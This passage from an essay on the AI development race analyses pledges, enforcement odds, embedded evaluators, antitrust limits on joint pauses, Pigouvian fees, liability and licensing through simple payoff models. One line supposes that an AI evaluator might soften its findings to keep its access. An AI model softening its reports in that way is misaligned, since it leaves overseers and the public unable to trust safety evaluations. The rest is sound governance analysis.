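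The table assumes that both companies keep the pledge. Without a penalty, each would gain 1 by breaking it. A penalty deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than 1, so it must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

Weak enforcement also makes signing unsafe. A company that keeps its word gets 0 if the other signatory cheats. If the chance of cheating is *c*, an honest company can expect 3 − 3*c* from the pledge. When *c* is above two thirds, that is less than it would get from an open race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that without outside enforcement, even a company that wants to cooperate can't credibly promise to maintain its safety standards.

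Computer programs can avoid the problem by reading each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a program, devised by the economist Preston McAfee, that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If a player alters their copy to cheat, the programs no longer match, and the other player's program defects. Companies can't submit their future decisions as code, so they need someone to inspect what they do internally.

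Most company safety policies have instead used if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Because the condition depends on the model and not on rivals, the first company to reach that capability may have to stop alone.

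Anthropic later came closer to the pledge in the table, but it stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. It said in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### How many have to sign

A pledge among more than two parties must specify how many signatures bring it into force. Suppose the ten herders' pledge needs six, the smallest number for whom holding back is worthwhile. None of the six wants to withdraw, because the pledge would then collapse, but the other four can keep adding animals. If the pledge needs all ten signatures, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal leaves everyone 10 worse off.

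Treaties involve the same choice. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect, because several, including the United States, have not ratified it.

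A treaty can also make staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that don't join, and a fund pays poorer members to replace the chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly give members access to chips or to each other's models.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The initial pause is unconditional, so the plan relies on the American lead being long enough for the talks.

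### Checking that rivals keep their word

Embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's September plan, could be the inspectors a pledge needs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught trouble like the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can watch models during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its commitments.

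An evaluator can tell rivals whether a company has kept its promise without revealing how the company's models work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers, so rivals have to trust METR's judgement.

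Full openness has its own dangers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research on players who can simulate each other before they act. These players can cooperate when distrust is the only barrier, but they can also use what they learn to make new threats.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That may be hard to arrange. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Evaluators with that much at stake in a partnership may find it harder to report bad news.

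The quality of access also varies. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Even good access only raises the chance of detection, and someone still has to impose the penalty. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

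### Permission to agree

Competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise pauses when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The table combines them with Felstead's view of the legal risk.

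| Arrangement | What holds a company to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| The companies agree to pause together | Their agreement with each other | High |
| Each company hires the same auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Lower, but still real |
| A law requires pauses | The law | Very low |

Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but also help prove that competitors made an agreement. A court might not accept safety as an antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

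Even asking for permission can be risky. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. As evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement that some talks would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or regulators could publish guidance on which ones they would accept. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted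 guidance. One expert said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A law requiring every leading company to pause would largely avoid the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would be more like the hockey league's helmet rule than a private pact among the players.

### Charging for the danger

A government can also charge people for harm instead of forbidding it. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an action does to others. For the ten herders it would be 18 per animal. A charge of 9 would be enough to stop them, but with a charge of 18, a herder will add an animal only if it is worth more to him than the 20 it costs the group.

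No world government exists to tax AI labs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary substitute. A matchmaker would arrange for labs to share computing power, data and discoveries, and would charge a fee to fund alignment research. Labs would use it because finding a suitable partner and negotiating terms alone is expensive. Since sharing speeds up AI development, the fee would equal the expected harm from that speedup.

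Suppose two labs are worth $1 trillion each and growing by 50% a year, and a deal would raise their combined value by 1%, or $20 billion. By Kapelko's formula, the deal would also lead them to finish their systems about two weeks sooner. If the labs would otherwise spend five years on safety research, and each year of it removes nearly a fifth of the remaining risk, losing two weeks of it raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points.

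- If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the fee is about $15 billion. The labs keep $5 billion between them, so they make the deal.
- If it would cost $100 trillion, the fee is about $300 billion. No lab would pay that for a share of $20 billion.

Kapelko expects the gains from sharing to be well above any reasonable fee. On these figures, that is true only if a catastrophe would cost less than about $7 trillion. If the danger is much greater, the correct fee still prevents harmful deals, but it raises no money. The fee also doesn't apply to labs that race without making deals.

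Labs might also use the matchmaker once and then deal with each other directly. Kapelko would exclude any lab caught doing this from future deals. In the $5 trillion example, each lab would save about $7.5 billion by avoiding the fee and lose about $2.5 billion on each later deal. With one deal a year, staying honest pays only if a lab values a dollar of next year's profit at more than about 75 cents today. A lab that expected to win the race soon might value it at less.

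The fund could even do harm, because some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if this overlap is too large, no number of deals will let safety catch up before the leading lab is ready to deploy its system. The fund would therefore have to measure the overlap for each project and reject those above a limit. Kapelko also concedes that government AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker.

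Safety research without much overlap could change the game from a deadlock into something like an assurance game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the figures used earlier and a yearly hazard of 0.08, both firms preferred racing to pacing. If safety advanced at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, pacing would be worth 6.25 to each firm and racing 5.6.

### Restraining competitors who want to race

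Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations, and that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. A lab worth $1 trillion that did $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it. If the disaster would have destroyed the company anyway, liability gives it no extra reason to be careful.

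Licensing can prevent the harm. Amodei wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine the most capable models. The government could then block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because the science of assessing such risks is poor, but he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

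Limits on concentrated power make winning less valuable. One example is a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a player who races alone must hand over 1.5 to the player who held back. Racing alone then yields 2.5 and restraining alone yields 1.5, so restraint is better whatever the other player does.

The same transfer doesn't stop players in a deadlock, who would still rather race together than both hold back. A stricter limit might stop them, such as a law that made the winner share its technology or barred it from using AI to gain political power. If this lowered each payoff from racing by 2.5, the payoffs would be 0.5 for a joint race, 1.5 for racing alone and 2 for joint restraint. The players would then be in an assurance game.

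These remedies need an authority stronger than the competitors. A government can have that authority over companies, but nobody has it over the United States and China. The two countries can only use weaker substitutes on each other, such as export controls and threats.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Each remedy can fail, or do harm, when it is applied to the wrong problem.

| Remedy | Actors who lack foresight or concern | Actors trapped by fear or incentives | Actors who prefer the race |
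|---|---|---|---|
| **Better character** | Works if it changes them enough | Often fails if they can't trust each other | Works only if it changes what they want |
| **Verified conditional pledges** | They may sign too late, or agree on the wrong limit | Works | They refuse, or sign and cheat |
| **Licensing and liability** | Works if the penalties come soon enough to matter to them | Works, but may be harsher than necessary | Works if someone can enforce it |

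Suppose an ethics course triples a player's concern for their rival, from a weight of 0.1 to 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player's gain from racing, after accounting for that concern, falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Because the gain is still positive, the player still races, even though the course worked as intended.

Assurances can be harmful when an actor prefers the race, because a player who trusts a false promise gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. A conditional pledge is less dangerous if the penalty is credible, because an actor who prefers the race will refuse to sign, and the other player is still free to respond. If the penalty isn't credible, an actor who prefers the race can sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

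The opposite mistake is to treat a frightened rival as an ambitious one. Threats and export controls may confirm its fears and give it another reason to race. A signal of peaceful intent that is hard to fake, or an offer of mutual inspection, might have worked better.

Rules also fail when nobody is willing to make or enforce them, the same second-order problem that villages have with their pastures. Even a willing enforcer may have other interests. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that mediators can use their position for their own benefit. An AI evaluator might soften its findings to keep its access, and a licensing agency might protect the companies it knows best.

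### The price of policing everyone

Rules become more intrusive when more people are able to cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

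- States can't police people well enough to stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in ten million would use one, that would be about 800 people. Moral education that succeeded with 99% of them would still leave about eight people who would use the weapon.

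He considers four remedies: restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two are too limited to be general solutions. For policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software that flags dangerous activity to officials. Global governance would deal with cases where states themselves are the danger, such as arms races.

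Bostrom did not claim that his hypothesis was true, and he warned that these powers could lead to tyranny. A government that can stop any crime can also stop any opposition, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Suppose total surveillance cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% but created a 10% risk of permanent tyranny. That would be a bad trade for anyone who thought the tyranny more than 80% as bad as the catastrophe.

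The AI race does not yet require freedom tags, the wearable surveillance devices described in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, so inspectors can concentrate on a few companies. If cheap hardware could one day train such models, inspectors would have to watch far more people. This is a reason to coordinate early, while only a few companies need inspecting.

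The dispute over antitrust exemptions involves the same fear on a smaller scale, since a pact that slows AI may also protect the companies already ahead. Rules can reduce the danger by limiting inspections to what the pact covers, having several organisations evaluate each company, and making emergency powers expire unless legislators renew them. But people have to insist on these precautions when the rules are being drafted, and the companies with the most to gain will probably help write them.

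### Where the remedies need one another

The ethics course that didn't stop the player from racing might still make a rule easier to enforce. A selfish player with a 50% chance of being caught will keep a pledge only if the penalty is above 2. If the player values the other's payoff at 0.3 of their own, a penalty above 0.2 is enough. Character training could therefore be worthwhile even if it never gets anyone to hold back voluntarily.

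People of good character also need ways to recognise each other. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), conditional cooperators may act defensively because they can't see each other's preferences, and a visible constraint on what they can do may solve this. Embedded evaluators could do the same for companies by letting careful ones prove that they are careful.

When competitors are ambitious, limiting the prize has to come before inspections and assurances. Players in a deadlock don't want what a conditional pledge offers, but inspections and assurances can work once a limit on the prize has turned the deadlock into an assurance game. Limiting the prize requires officials willing to confront powerful companies, and voters who support those officials.

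Time for reflection depends on coordination, because a company that waits alone may lose its lead. But even with a pact to wait, someone has to use the time to find out whether the next model is safe, and be willing to extend the wait if it isn't.
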